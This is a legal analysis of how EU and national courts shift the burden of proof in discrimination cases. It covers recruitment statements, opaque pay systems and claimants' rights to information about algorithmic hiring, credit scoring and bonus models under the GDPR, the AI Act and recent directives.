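Statistics can also support a claim of direct discrimination, for instance if an employer has recruited nobody of the claimant's origin for years. In 2016, the French Court of Cassation accepted that research showing that police often carried out discriminatory identity checks on certain minorities could move the burden of proof when combined with witness reports of the check in dispute. Courts should weigh such facts together, as the Court of Justice did with the company's conduct in *CHEZ*.

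Even strong facts do not always shift the burden of proof. In another French case of 2016, an employer dismissed a woman who had often been ill and blamed the disruption caused by her absences. The reason was false, but the Court of Cassation still required further evidence that she was dismissed because of her illness. Illness is not itself a protected ground in EU law, though a long illness can amount to a disability. Ringelheim thinks the court misapplied the rule, since the false reason should have created the presumption of discrimination. Her criticism is convincing, because an employer that gives a false reason is often hiding the true one.

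### Public statements and missing victims

In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian garage-door company that was recruiting fitters said publicly that he could not employ "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, but the court in Brussels dismissed the case because nobody had shown, even by presumption, that the firm had rejected an applicant because of ethnic origin.

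Ireland and the United Kingdom supported that view before the Court of Justice. They pointed out that the directive defines direct discrimination as a situation in which a person "is treated" less favourably, which seems to presuppose a victim. The Court answered that the directive aims at a socially inclusive labour market and covers recruitment conditions as well as individual refusals. Such an announcement is likely to deter people from applying, and people who never apply cannot complain of being rejected. The announcement was therefore itself direct discrimination.

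Under the directive's separate rules on who may sue, states must give access to justice to people who consider themselves wronged and to organisations acting for or in support of them. States can also let an equality body or association sue without a complainant, as Belgium had done.

The Court also held that such statements are enough to create a presumption that the firm discriminates in recruitment. The firm could rebut it by showing that its actual recruitment did not match the director's words. It is unclear how this fits with the finding that the announcement was itself discriminatory. Proof that the firm had hired immigrant fitters throughout would answer the allegation about its recruitment, but people who had heard the director might still have decided not to apply.

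The remarks in *Accept* came from George Becali, who presented himself as the "patron" of the Romanian football club FC Steaua București but had no legal power to recruit anybody. He was asked in February 2010 about the transfer of a player who was rumoured to be gay, and said he would never accept a homosexual in the team, even if he had to close the club. In the interview, as reproduced in *Case C-81/12 Accept v. Consiliul National pentru Combaterea Discriminarii* (Ionescu, 2014), he said he would rather have fielded a junior. The organisation Accept complained to Romania's equality body. The equality body decided that the remarks had nothing to do with employment, since they did not come from an employer or a recruiter, and gave Mr Becali a warning for harassment.

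The Court of Justice disagreed about employment, according to its press release *Homophobic statements by the 'patron' of a professional football club* (2013). The club could not defeat the presumption by arguing that Mr Becali had no authority to bind it, because he claimed and appeared to play an important role in its management. The national court could also take into account that the club had not clearly distanced itself from him. The club did not have to prove that it had hired gay players, because requiring this would have intruded on their privacy.

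In *NH*, an Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would not want to employ homosexual people in his firm, which was not recruiting at the time, and an association of lawyers sued him for damages. According to the Court's press release, *Homophobic statements constitute discrimination in employment and occupation* (2020), the firm need not have a vacancy or plan one, but the link between the statement and its recruitment must not be hypothetical. National courts must consider whether the speaker has, or may seem to have, a decisive influence on recruitment, what was said, and whether it was said in public. Even an offensive remark would fail this test if the speaker had no connection to any employer.

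The lawyer invoked freedom of expression. The Court replied that the directive restricts only statements that amount to discrimination in employment, and that the protection it gives could become illusory if employers could escape liability by calling such statements personal opinions. The Court also held that Italy may give such an association an automatic right to sue, including for damages, even when there is no identified victim. The directive does not require this, so the same broadcast might go unchallenged in a country without such a rule.

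### Germany, France and the United Kingdom

Section 22 of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) requires a party to prove *Indizien*, meaning circumstantial facts, that suggest a disadvantage because of a protected ground. The other party must then prove that it did not break the law. The Federal Labour Court generally asks whether the facts make it predominantly likely that the ground was at least one cause. This test is more demanding than the Irish one, but some facts meet it easily. In a 2010 case, a company had advertised for a "young" lawyer, rejected an applicant born in 1958 without an interview and hired a 33-year-old woman. The court held that the advertisement was enough to raise the presumption of age discrimination.

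In October 2025 the same court relaxed the test for equal pay. A regional court had refused to presume discrimination because the claimant relied mainly on a single better-paid man. The Federal Labour Court held that one male colleague who does equal work for higher pay is enough to raise the presumption, and that EU law does not allow courts to also require a predominant likelihood of discrimination.

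Under the French Labour Code, employees must "present" facts that suggest discrimination, whereas under the German act they must prove such facts. In France, the employer must then show that objective factors unrelated to discrimination explain its decision, and the judge can order any investigation they consider useful before deciding. The Court of Cassation requires judges to consider the employee's facts as a whole. A French claimant with several weak pieces of evidence may therefore have better prospects than a German claimant with the same evidence, although a French judge can still find that the evidence does not suggest discrimination.

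The United Kingdom wrote the rule into its Equality Act 2010 while it was an EU member, and its Supreme Court interpreted it in *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021). Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with a degree in computing, alleged race discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than thirty other jobs at Royal Mail, mostly in information technology. Royal Mail called two managers who knew the recruitment process, but none of the people who had rejected him. Mr Efobi had no evidence about the successful candidates.

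Mr Efobi argued that the wording of the Equality Act 2010 had freed claimants from having to prove anything at the first stage, and that the tribunal should have drawn conclusions from the employer's missing witnesses. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. A claimant must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a tribunal could find discrimination. Tribunals may draw a common-sense inference from a witness's absence, but they don't have to. Even if the successful candidates had been of another race, no evidence showed that Mr Efobi was at least as well qualified as they were.

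*Efobi* does not bind courts in the EU, and *Meister* (2012) gives them a reason to be more generous to claimants. In that case the Court of Justice held that a respondent's refusal to give any information can be one of the facts that raise the presumption of discrimination. But silence alone is not enough under either decision, and a court in the EU could well have dismissed Mr Efobi's claim on the same evidence.

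### The European Court of Human Rights

The Convention contains no rule on the burden of proof. When a law openly treats two groups differently, the European Court of Human Rights requires the state to justify the difference. When the motive is in dispute, it decides case by case whether to move the burden. Its general standard is proof "beyond reasonable doubt", although strong and consistent inferences can meet it.

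In *Nachova* (2005), Bulgarian military police shot dead two unarmed Roma conscripts who were fleeing arrest. A neighbour testified that an officer insulted him as a Gypsy shortly afterwards. A chamber required Bulgaria to disprove a racist motive, because the authorities had failed to investigate one. The Grand Chamber reheard the case and declined to shift the burden, since Bulgaria would have had to prove that an officer did not have a particular attitude. It found that racism had not been shown to have caused the deaths, but that Bulgaria had breached Article 14 by not investigating whether it had. Two years later, in *D.H.*, the Grand Chamber did shift the burden, based on school statistics. That case concerned the effects of a system and did not depend on any official's motives.

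Two rulings on identity checks show how much the national courts' findings matter. In *Muhammad v. Spain* (2022), the Spanish courts had found that the man's behaviour prompted the check, and the European Court of Human Rights did not move the burden to Spain. *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a Black Swiss man whom police stopped at Zurich's main station because, according to the officer, he had looked away. A Zurich court later found that there had been no objective reason for the check, but left open whether his skin colour was the cause. Together with reports of racial profiling by Swiss police, that finding created a presumption of discrimination, which Switzerland failed to rebut.

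Under the directives, a claimant whose facts are strong enough has a right to have the burden of proof moved to the respondent, so EU law is the better route wherever a directive applies. But many police checks and other official measures fall outside the directives, and the people affected have to rely on the European Court of Human Rights, whose approach is less predictable.

### A claimant who knows only that software rejected her

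Suppose a woman of 52, born in Turkey, meets every requirement in a job advertisement. She applies online at ten in the evening and receives a standard rejection eleven minutes later. The speed suggests that software made the decision, but doesn't connect the decision with her age, sex or origin. On these facts alone, the burden of proof would probably stay with her.

Further rejections would add little evidence. If employers invite 5% of applicants, a person with average chances has about a 21% chance of being rejected by all thirty employers she applies to (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If several employers use the same product, thirty rejections may also be one judgment repeated thirty times. Like the French research on police checks, studies that found bias in other companies' models can support other facts but can hardly replace them. Evidence that she met the requirements helps more, as it did for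 the Nigerian borrower, but less if hundreds of other qualified applicants were also turned away. Complaints from other rejected applicants of her age, sex or origin could also help, since Belgian law lists repeated reports to the equality body among the facts that can raise a presumption of direct discrimination.

She would have much stronger evidence if she resubmitted the same CV with a birth year twenty years later and received an invitation, because age would then be the obvious explanation. The employer might answer that the pool of applicants had changed in the meantime or that its language model gives varying results, so she should repeat the test several times.

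Timing could also be enough to shift the burden of proof. Suppose a delivery platform's software offers a courier about thirty shifts a month until he registers a disability, and four in the month after. The drop resembles the dismissal in Leuven, and the platform would have to show what else had changed.

Statements about the system can matter as much as its results. An online form that screens out anyone who is not a "digital native" resembles the German advertisement for a young lawyer. If the software supplier's brochure promises to find "young talent", the claimant could cite *Accept* and *NH* against the employer. The supplier cannot bind the employer, but its product selects the applicants, so the supplier may appear to have a decisive influence on recruitment. No court has ruled on this, and an employer that publicly rejected that promise and switched off the feature would be in a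 better position. *Feryn* is less useful against a secret age limit in the software, because the limit does not deter people who are unaware of it, and the claimant would first have to discover it.

In an indirect discrimination claim, she can challenge the use of the tool itself as a practice, but she needs evidence of its effect on a group, perhaps from a published audit. If she learns that the tool marks down career breaks, she may not need figures, because judges know that more women than men interrupt their careers to care for children. Belgian law expressly accepts facts of common knowledge as a basis for presuming indirect discrimination.

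The pay case *Royal Copenhagen* (1995), listed as *Dansk Industri* in Marguerite Bolger's training slides of May 2026, suggests how a court might treat figures about a system that nobody outside the company can explain. It concerned men and women doing piecework in a Danish ceramics factory. The Court of Justice held that a difference in average pay was not enough to establish discrimination, because it might reflect differences in how much individual workers produced. But if the factors behind the variable part of the pay could not be identified, the employer might have to prove that there was no discrimination. By analogy, a moderate gap in pass rates might move the burden more easily if the employer cannot say what produced the scores. An unexplained score without such a gap would probably not move it.

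## Obtaining evidence that the respondent holds

A rejected applicant can prove what she sent and what answer she received, but the employer holds the other applications, the recruiters' notes and the settings of the software. Advocate General Mengozzi, whom Ringelheim quotes, warned the Court of Justice in 2012 that an employer who withholds such material can "make his decisions virtually unchallengeable". However, a general right to see it would expose other applicants' data and let anyone who had been turned down search the employer's files for a reason to sue. The Court has therefore refused claimants a right to see this material, while allowing national courts to draw conclusions from an employer's refusal to disclose it. More recent EU legislation adds rights to information, several of which are aimed at automated systems.

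### Opaque pay in *Danfoss*

The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in the same pay grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements, mainly for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew only their total pay, not which criteria the company had applied to them or what each was worth, so a woman could not find out why a man doing the same work earned more.

A union complained to an arbitration board on behalf of two women, one in the laboratory and one in goods reception and dispatch. It showed that men in the two women's grades earned more on average than women, but it lost in April 1985 because its figures covered too few people. It returned with pay figures for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986. The men in this group earned 6.85% more on average than the women.

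The Court of Justice ruled on this second claim in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening, acting for Danfoss* (1989). It held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate once a woman has shown, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men. Women who cannot see how the supplements arise can compare only averages, and they could not effectively enforce equal pay if that comparison did not shift the burden of proof. The Court added that, to rebut the claim, the employer will have to explain how it applied its criteria, which will make the system transparent.

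Opacity alone was not enough. The system was just as opaque in 1985, when the union lost for lack of figures.

### Refusals in *Kelly* and *Meister*

Patrick Kelly, a qualified teacher, applied in December 2001 for a master's course in social work at University College Dublin. The university rejected him, and he complained of sex discrimination, arguing that he was better qualified than the least qualified woman offered a place. To prove this, he asked for the application forms and scoring sheets of the candidates it had preferred. The university offered him some of the information but refused to disclose unredacted documents.

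In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), the Court held that the rule on the burden of proof does not entitle a claimant to information about the other candidates' qualifications. It added that refusing to disclose the information could still risk undermining the directive's aim. The Irish court had to check whether it did, while respecting EU rules on confidentiality, including data protection.

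Galina Meister, born in Russia in 1961, had a Russian engineering degree that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. She applied to the company Speech Design for a job as an experienced software developer and was rejected without an interview. When the company repeated the advertisement, she applied again and was rejected in the same way. The company gave no reasons. She sued for discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin and asked for the file of the person hired, but did not receive it.

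The Court again found no right to the file in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012). But it held that the German court could consider the company's refusal to give Meister any access when deciding whether the facts raised a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise and had twice failed to invite her to an interview. Germany's Federal Labour Court still dismissed her claim in April 2013.

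Ringelheim infers from the two rulings that data protection may justify disclosing only part of the information, but that a complete refusal may count against the respondent. If so, a well-advised employer will always disclose something, such as the successful applicant's CV with the name, age and sex removed. That may be enough to avoid an inference of discrimination, although the claimant needs those details to show that someone outside her group was treated better.

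National procedure can fill part of the gap. In Ireland, the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears discrimination complaints, can itself require the parties to provide information. Irish employees may also send the employer a standard questionnaire before they sue. In a 2006 case, a brewery ignored the questionnaire without explanation, and the Labour Court inferred that the answers would have shown that the claimant and her comparator did like work. Ringelheim found few decisions that drew such an inference openly. French and Belgian judges can order a party to produce a document, but only if there is already some other evidence. In March 2023, France's Court of Cassation upheld an order that gave a woman the payslips of eight male colleagues, with most personal details blacked out but their names, grades and pay visible. Mr Kelly had sought similar information, and the judgment in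 his case does not prevent a national court from ordering its disclosure.

### General figures in *Schuch-Ghannadan*

Sometimes the claimant lacks evidence about a whole group rather than one rival. Austrian law allowed universities to employ certain full-time staff on successive fixed-term contracts for up to six years and part-time staff for up to eight. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan worked at the Medical University of Vienna under eleven such contracts between 2002 and 2014. She argued that the longer limit made part-timers wait longer for a permanent post, and that most part-timers were women. She could show that most part-timers in the Austrian labour market were women, but she had no access to figures on the university staff covered by the rule.

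The Court held in 2019 that general labour market figures are enough where a claimant has little or no access to more specific ones. Kager (2020) approves of this ruling in *An undefined number of consecutive fixed-term contracts* and notes that Austria's Supreme Court already accepted women's greater likelihood of working part-time as prima facie evidence.

National statistics help a claimant only if she knows which criterion harmed her. They cover part-time workers, for example, but not people to whom a hiring model gave a score of 69. A claimant who cannot see the model's results therefore often gains most from finding out which variables it uses, such as career breaks.

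### *Danfoss* and models that nobody can explain

Suppose a company sets annual bonuses with a model trained on managers' past decisions. The model uses 300 variables, and neither the staff nor the managers can say why one employee received €2,000 and another €3,000. Among 160 people doing equal work, women's bonuses are on average 7% lower than men's.

These facts are close to those of *Danfoss*. There the company presumably knew its own criteria and did not disclose them, whereas here the company cannot explain its bonuses either. This difference should not matter, because the Court's reasoning depended on what the employees could find out, not on the employer's good faith. A company that cannot explain its bonuses also cannot give the explanation that the Court expected from an employer in rebuttal. Since the company chose the system, it is reasonable for it to bear the risk that the bonuses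 cannot be explained.

The company might answer by handing over the complete list of variables and weights, so that its system no longer "totally" lacks transparency. This would literally tell employees which criteria apply and how much each counts, but nobody can work out from 300 interacting weights why women receive less. The company might also use software that estimates how much each variable contributed to a score. Such estimates are useful but approximate, and different methods can rank the variables differently. A judge should ask whether the explanation accounts for the gap between men and women, because an explanation of one employee's bonus may not do so.

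The analogy is weaker in recruitment. The questions put to the Court in *Danfoss* presupposed equal work, so a difference in average pay called for an explanation. Two thousand applicants for a job are not equally qualified, so a difference in pass rates may have an innocent cause. A claimant can reduce this problem by counting only applicants who meet the advertised requirements. She can also point out that the Court relied in *Danfoss* on an earlier recruitment judgment, in which it had condemned an opaque selection system because national courts could not review it. In *Meister*, however, the Court treated the employer's silence about a rejection as one fact among several. The two rulings are compatible because Ms Meister had no figures. Secrecy moves the burden of proof when there is also a reliable statistical gap, but may or may not do so when the claimant can show only that she was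 well qualified.

In *Danfoss*, the Danish union could obtain the pay of 157 workers. An applicant cannot find out how a tool scored the other 1,999 applicants, so she cannot rely on *Danfoss* until somebody obtains those results.

### Rights to information about automated systems

Several EU laws now require companies to disclose something about their systems. Regulations, unlike directives, apply directly.

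| Law | Who may ask | What they can obtain | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The person whose data the system used | Own data and an explanation of the automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputed; safely from December 2027 |
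| AI Act, Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documentation that the act requires | Depends on the same dates |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, their representatives and authorities | Main parameters, reasons for decisions, evaluations | National law due 2 December 2026 |
| Pay Transparency Directive, Articles 7 and 20 | Workers; courts in equal pay cases | Average pay by sex; evidence in the employer's control | National law due 7 June 2026 |
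| Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 | Equality bodies, or another authority that conducts inquiries | Information needed for an inquiry | National law due 19 June 2026 |

### Explanations under the GDPR

The GDPR entitles people to a free copy of their data, normally within a month. Anyone subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. People do not have to say why they want their data. In *FT* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted to use them to sue his dentist.

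Two judgments on credit scores made these rights more useful. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The agency told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the variables and their weights secret. It argued that only the bank made a decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not have the information to do so.

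The same reasoning probably covers a company that scores job applicants and sells the results to employers. If the software processes applications on the employer's behalf, the employer must provide the explanation. It will be harder for applicants when a recruiter reads every application with the score beside it, because they must then show that the recruiter mostly followed the score, and only the employer knows whether that happened.

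*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) decided what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ordered a proper explanation in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, thought the agency had already done enough.

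The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

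That suggestion is useful in a discrimination case. If a bank tells a refused customer that she would have got the loan with two more years in her job, she can ask whether a different date of birth or sex would also have changed the result. If the bank confirms that either would have, she has evidence of direct discrimination from the bank itself. But the judgment does not specify who chooses the changes to be explained, and a bank will prefer to mention ones that don't suggest discrimination. A claimant should therefore name the protected ground and any proxies she suspects, such as her postcode, in her request.

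An explanation of one decision does not show how the system treats groups. To verify the agency's account, the expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted it to disclose the scores it had given other people under the same calculation rule in the six months before and after the woman's own. Those scores could also be used to compare groups. The Court did not order their disclosure. It held that a company that believes the requested information contains other people's data or trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austrian law could not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake.

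A judge may therefore see material that the claimant never sees. This is better than refusing disclosure outright, but the claimant cannot contest figures she has not seen. EU law on trade secret litigation offers one model, in which courts restrict access to confidential documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

The law is unsettled on whether a false or missing explanation can help raise a presumption of discrimination. *Meister* supports this when the company refuses to disclose any information. In *Otero Ramos*, a hospital's failure to carry out a required risk assessment counted against it, and failing to give a required explanation seems similar. The argument would be strongest where the explanation contradicts the decision, as it did in the Vienna case.

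Delay is a practical obstacle. A company has one month to reply and can extend this by two more, while German law long gave rejected applicants only two months to claim compensation. The Austrian woman was still litigating more than five years after she won her order. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Under this rule, employers could argue that collecting evidence for a lawsuit is such a purpose, and a case like *FT* could be decided differently.

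### The AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions that a deployer, meaning the organisation using a system, takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if the decision is not fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it mostly matters where a human made the final choice.

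It covers nearly all the uses listed in the act's Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, and public benefits. Private tenant selection is not on the list, so a landlord's software is covered only if it counts as a creditworthiness check. This omission is significant because Directive 2000/43 covers housing.

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies if the state has designated them, obtain documentation that companies must keep under the act, including the technical documentation with the provider's bias metrics. It gives no rights to individuals. If the documents are insufficient, the body can ask the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, to organise a test of the system. The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendment routed the requests for documents through that authority too. An equality body must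 respect the confidentiality of the documents it obtains, so it may be able to use them for its own assessment more easily than to pass them on to a claimant.

It is unclear whether Articles 77 and 86 already apply. Their chapter was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties that the 2026 amendment postponed to December 2027 are in a different chapter. A claimant can therefore argue that she already has a right to an explanation. The deployer will answer that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules apply. The deployer's reading seems more likely. In any case, providers do not yet have to keep most of the documents that Article 77 would make accessible.

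The transitional rules also exempt systems that were in use before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer who keeps an old screening tool unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 after December 2027. Frequent retraining may end the exemption if a court regards it as a significant design change.

### Platform workers, pay and equality bodies

The Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps, such as delivery or taxi platforms, stronger rights to information. Platforms must tell them which automated systems they use, what the main parameters are and how much weight each has. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that such a system took or supported, even if a person approved it. Platforms must also evaluate their systems at least every two years, including the effects on equal treatment, and show the evaluation to workers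 and authorities on request.

The courier whose shifts fell from thirty a month to four after he registered a disability could ask which parameters reduced his shifts, and whether the platform's last evaluation found that couriers with disabilities get fewer shifts. National courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, but only in proceedings about the directive's own rules, so a courier who sues only for discrimination may need to add a claim that the platform failed to inform him. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to introduce these rights, and a courier on a private platform cannot rely on them until national law introduces them.

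In pay cases, EU law now gives claimants much of the information that the union in *Danfoss* lacked. Under Article 7 of the Pay Transparency Directive, workers can ask for the average pay of men and of women who do the same work or work of equal value, and the employer must answer within two months. Employers with at least 150 workers must report their pay gaps from June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 from June 2031. If the answer to a worker's request would reveal an identifiable colleague's pay, a member state may restrict the figures to workers' representatives, the labour inspectorate or the equality body. These bodies can then advise the worker on whether she has a case.

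Article 18 goes further than *Danfoss* by moving the burden to an employer who has breached the directive's transparency duties, without requiring figures from the worker. These duties include making the criteria for setting pay easily accessible. The company whose model sets bonuses for reasons nobody can state would probably breach this duty, and a single employee could then move the burden without collecting data on 160 people. Under Article 20, courts in equal pay cases must be able to order an employer to produce relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information, with measures to protect it. No equivalent rule covers hiring or dismissal.

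Equality bodies may become the most useful way for everyone else to get evidence. Where they conduct inquiries under Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, they can ask for the results of all 2,000 applicants, which no individual can. But a state may forbid inquiries while a court is hearing the same case, so a claimant is normally better off going to the equality body before she sues.

### Measuring discrimination without sensitive data

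Access to results is of little use if nobody knows which applicants belong to the protected group. A lender, for example, needs to know which applicants are Roma to find out whether its model disadvantages them. The GDPR forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This restricts testing for bias on four of the six protected grounds, counting disability as health. The prohibition doesn't cover sex and age, so an employer can check its tool for bias against women or older people with data it already has.

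In *OT* (2022), the Court held that the rule also protects data that indirectly reveal sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name. The rule probably also covers estimates of applicants' ethnic origin based on their surnames.

Explicit consent is one exception, but applicants may refuse, or feel unable to refuse. Suppose 40 of 2,000 applicants are Roma and half of them agree to say so. If the tool passes 40% of all applicants but only 4 of these 20, their pass rate is 20%, half the average. A tool that treated them like everybody else would still pass four or fewer of them by chance about one time in twenty. Another exception allows processing that is necessary to establish or defend a legal claim. It helps once there is a dispute, but it is doubtful whether it covers routine checks by a company that nobody has accused.

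Countries also differ in their approach to ethnic data. Ringelheim notes that Ireland's census has asked about ethnicity since 2006, while France's Constitutional Council held in 2007 that studies of discrimination may use objective facts such as names or geographic origin but not data on race or ethnicity. Claimants in France may therefore have to rely on indirect indicators in cases where Irish claimants can compare their figures with the census.

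The legislature first addressed this problem in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It could not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and it had to delete them once it had corrected the bias.

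These conditions protect the people in the data, but they also limit what can serve as evidence. A claimant's expert cannot repeat the provider's test if the provider is not allowed to share the data and has since deleted them. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, however, and an equality body might obtain it under Article 77. The article also did not cover deployers. An employer who bought a tool could not rely on it to check how the tool treated its own applicants, although a tool that is fair on the provider's data may not be fair on the employer's.

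The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extended the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. It also required only that processing be "necessary". The Council wanted to restore the stricter wording, and the agreement it reached with Parliament in May 2026 did so. The wider permission removes one excuse for not testing, but it does not oblige anyone to collect the data or any applicant to provide them.

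The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, bars platforms from using their automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation from personal data. The ban is meant to stop profiling, but a platform may cite it as a reason for not checking whether its system disadvantages a group. The ban arguably does not cover a separate audit whose results never reach the system that assigns the work. The directive's duty to evaluate effects on equal treatment supports that reading, since an evaluation that cannot distinguish between groups would reveal little about those effects.

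Tests with invented applicants avoid the problem because the sensitive data belong to nobody, although such tests can miss the effect of proxies.

### The German reform

In a 2023 legal opinion for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh recommended amending the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) to mention automated decisions expressly, require operators to disclose more about their systems, and ease claimants' burden of proof. Germany took up a reform of the act in 2026, but critics say the bill omits algorithmic discrimination.

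Supporters of the bill can correctly reply that the act's existing definitions already cover software. They can add that the GDPR and the AI Act apply in Germany without a national statute, but those laws leave a gap on proof. The GDPR may oblige an employer to explain a rejection, but neither it nor the AI Act sets out the consequences in a discrimination case if the employer does not. After *Meister*, a German court may take the employer's silence into account, but Ms Meister's own defeat shows that this may help a claimant very little. A rule modelled on Article 18 of the Pay Transparency Directive would close the gap by requiring an employer that failed to explain its software to prove that it had not discriminated.

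## How a respondent rebuts or justifies

Once the burden of proof has shifted, the respondent can rebut the presumption of discrimination by proving that the alleged difference did not exist or had nothing to do with the protected ground. Alternatively, it can justify a neutral rule by accepting that the rule disadvantages a group and showing a good enough reason for it.

### Rebutting the presumption

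A respondent mostly rebuts a claim of indirect discrimination by disputing the figures, for instance by showing that the gap is due to chance. To rebut a claim of direct discrimination, it has to explain why it acted. In *WABE and Müller*, a Hamburg nursery operator, WABE, had warned a Muslim carer for wearing a headscarf despite its ban on visible signs of belief. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) noted that WABE had also made another employee remove a cross, which suggested that it treated everybody alike. The Hamburg court still had to check whether it did, and the removal of one cross would be weak evidence if other employees had kept theirs.

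Under *CHEZ*, an employer with one lawful and one unlawful reason cannot rebut the presumption by showing that the lawful reason would have been enough. Proving this can still reduce the compensation, however. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), where a man had answered an advertisement for a female assistant, the Court allowed national law to cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, provided the employer proves this.

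A company that used a model can show that the protected ground was not an input, rerun the claimant's application with the ground changed, and test whether other variables acted as proxies for it. It can do this only if it kept the claimant's data and the version of the model that scored her. If it has overwritten that version, it cannot reproduce the score, and because it bears the burden of proof, the missing evidence counts against it. Pointing to a human recruiter's final choice does not help if the recruiter saw only the applicants the software had passed.

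### Exceptions for direct discrimination

A respondent that cannot rebut a claim of direct discrimination must rely on an exception in the legislation. The main ones are positive action, the genuine occupational requirement, and the special rules for religious employers, single-sex services and age. The Court interprets these exceptions narrowly. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a French company dismissed an engineer after a customer objected to her headscarf. The Court held that an occupational requirement must follow objectively from the nature or context of the work, and a customer's wishes do not meet that test.

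Group statistics have occasionally been enough to justify an age limit. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for firefighters in the German state of Hesse, relying on medical data showing that very few people over 45 are fit enough to fight fires. But in *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for local police in the Spanish city of Oviedo because fitness tests would have been sufficient.

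The separate exception for age is also less useful to companies than its wording suggests. In *Age Concern England* (2009), the Court explained that it covers social policy aims, not an individual employer's interest in cutting costs or becoming more competitive. A company whose hiring model uses date of birth because older recruits cost more in sick pay is pursuing its own interest, so the exception probably won't protect it.

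### The test in *Bilka*

The German department store Bilka gave part-time employees a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber von Hartz, a sales assistant, moved to part-time work after eleven years and received no pension. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers generally refused to work in the late afternoon and on Saturdays.

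In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the Court held that a wish to employ as few part-timers as possible could justify excluding them from an occupational pension scheme. Bilka had to satisfy the German court that this aim met "a real need" of the business and that the means were appropriate and necessary. The German court could have asked whether part-timers at Bilka refused Saturday work, whether a pension decades away made anyone work full-time, and whether extra pay for Saturdays would have solved the problem. The Court also held that an employer need not design its pension scheme around the difficulties of people with family responsibilities.

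Tobler's 2022 report for the European Commission, *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, finds that the Court accepts aims as legitimate fairly easily and that respondents have more trouble justifying the means. In *Kalliri*, a typical case, Greece set a minimum height for police cadets. The Court accepted the aim of an effective police force, but some police work needs little strength, and where strength matters, Greece could test for it directly instead of inferring it from height.

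*Violeta Villar Láiz v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social* (2019) shows how closely the Court can examine necessity. Spain argued that part-timers should receive smaller pensions because they had worked and contributed less. The Court agreed, but found that basing the pension on their lower earnings already achieved this. The further reduction for part-time work, which gave Ms Villar Láiz a percentage of 53% instead of the 80.04% she claimed, went beyond what the aim required.

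A respondent can rely on a justification it did not have in mind from the start. In *Schönheit and Becker* (2003), the Court allowed a member state to justify a rule with reasons other than those it gave when adopting it. By analogy, a company may be able to rely on a study of its hiring tool that it commissioned after being sued, although a judge may find that study less persuasive than one that led the company to choose the tool.

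### Generalisations, cost and length of service

In *Seymour-Smith*, the British government argued that its two-year condition encouraged recruitment because employers feared claims for unfair dismissal. The Court replied that "mere generalisations" about a measure's capacity to encourage recruitment prove neither that its aim is unrelated to sex nor that it is suitable. But it also said that a state need only show that it could reasonably have considered the measure suitable, and the government won on that basis in the House of Lords. Private employers cannot count on this leeway, which exists because states need room to make social policy.

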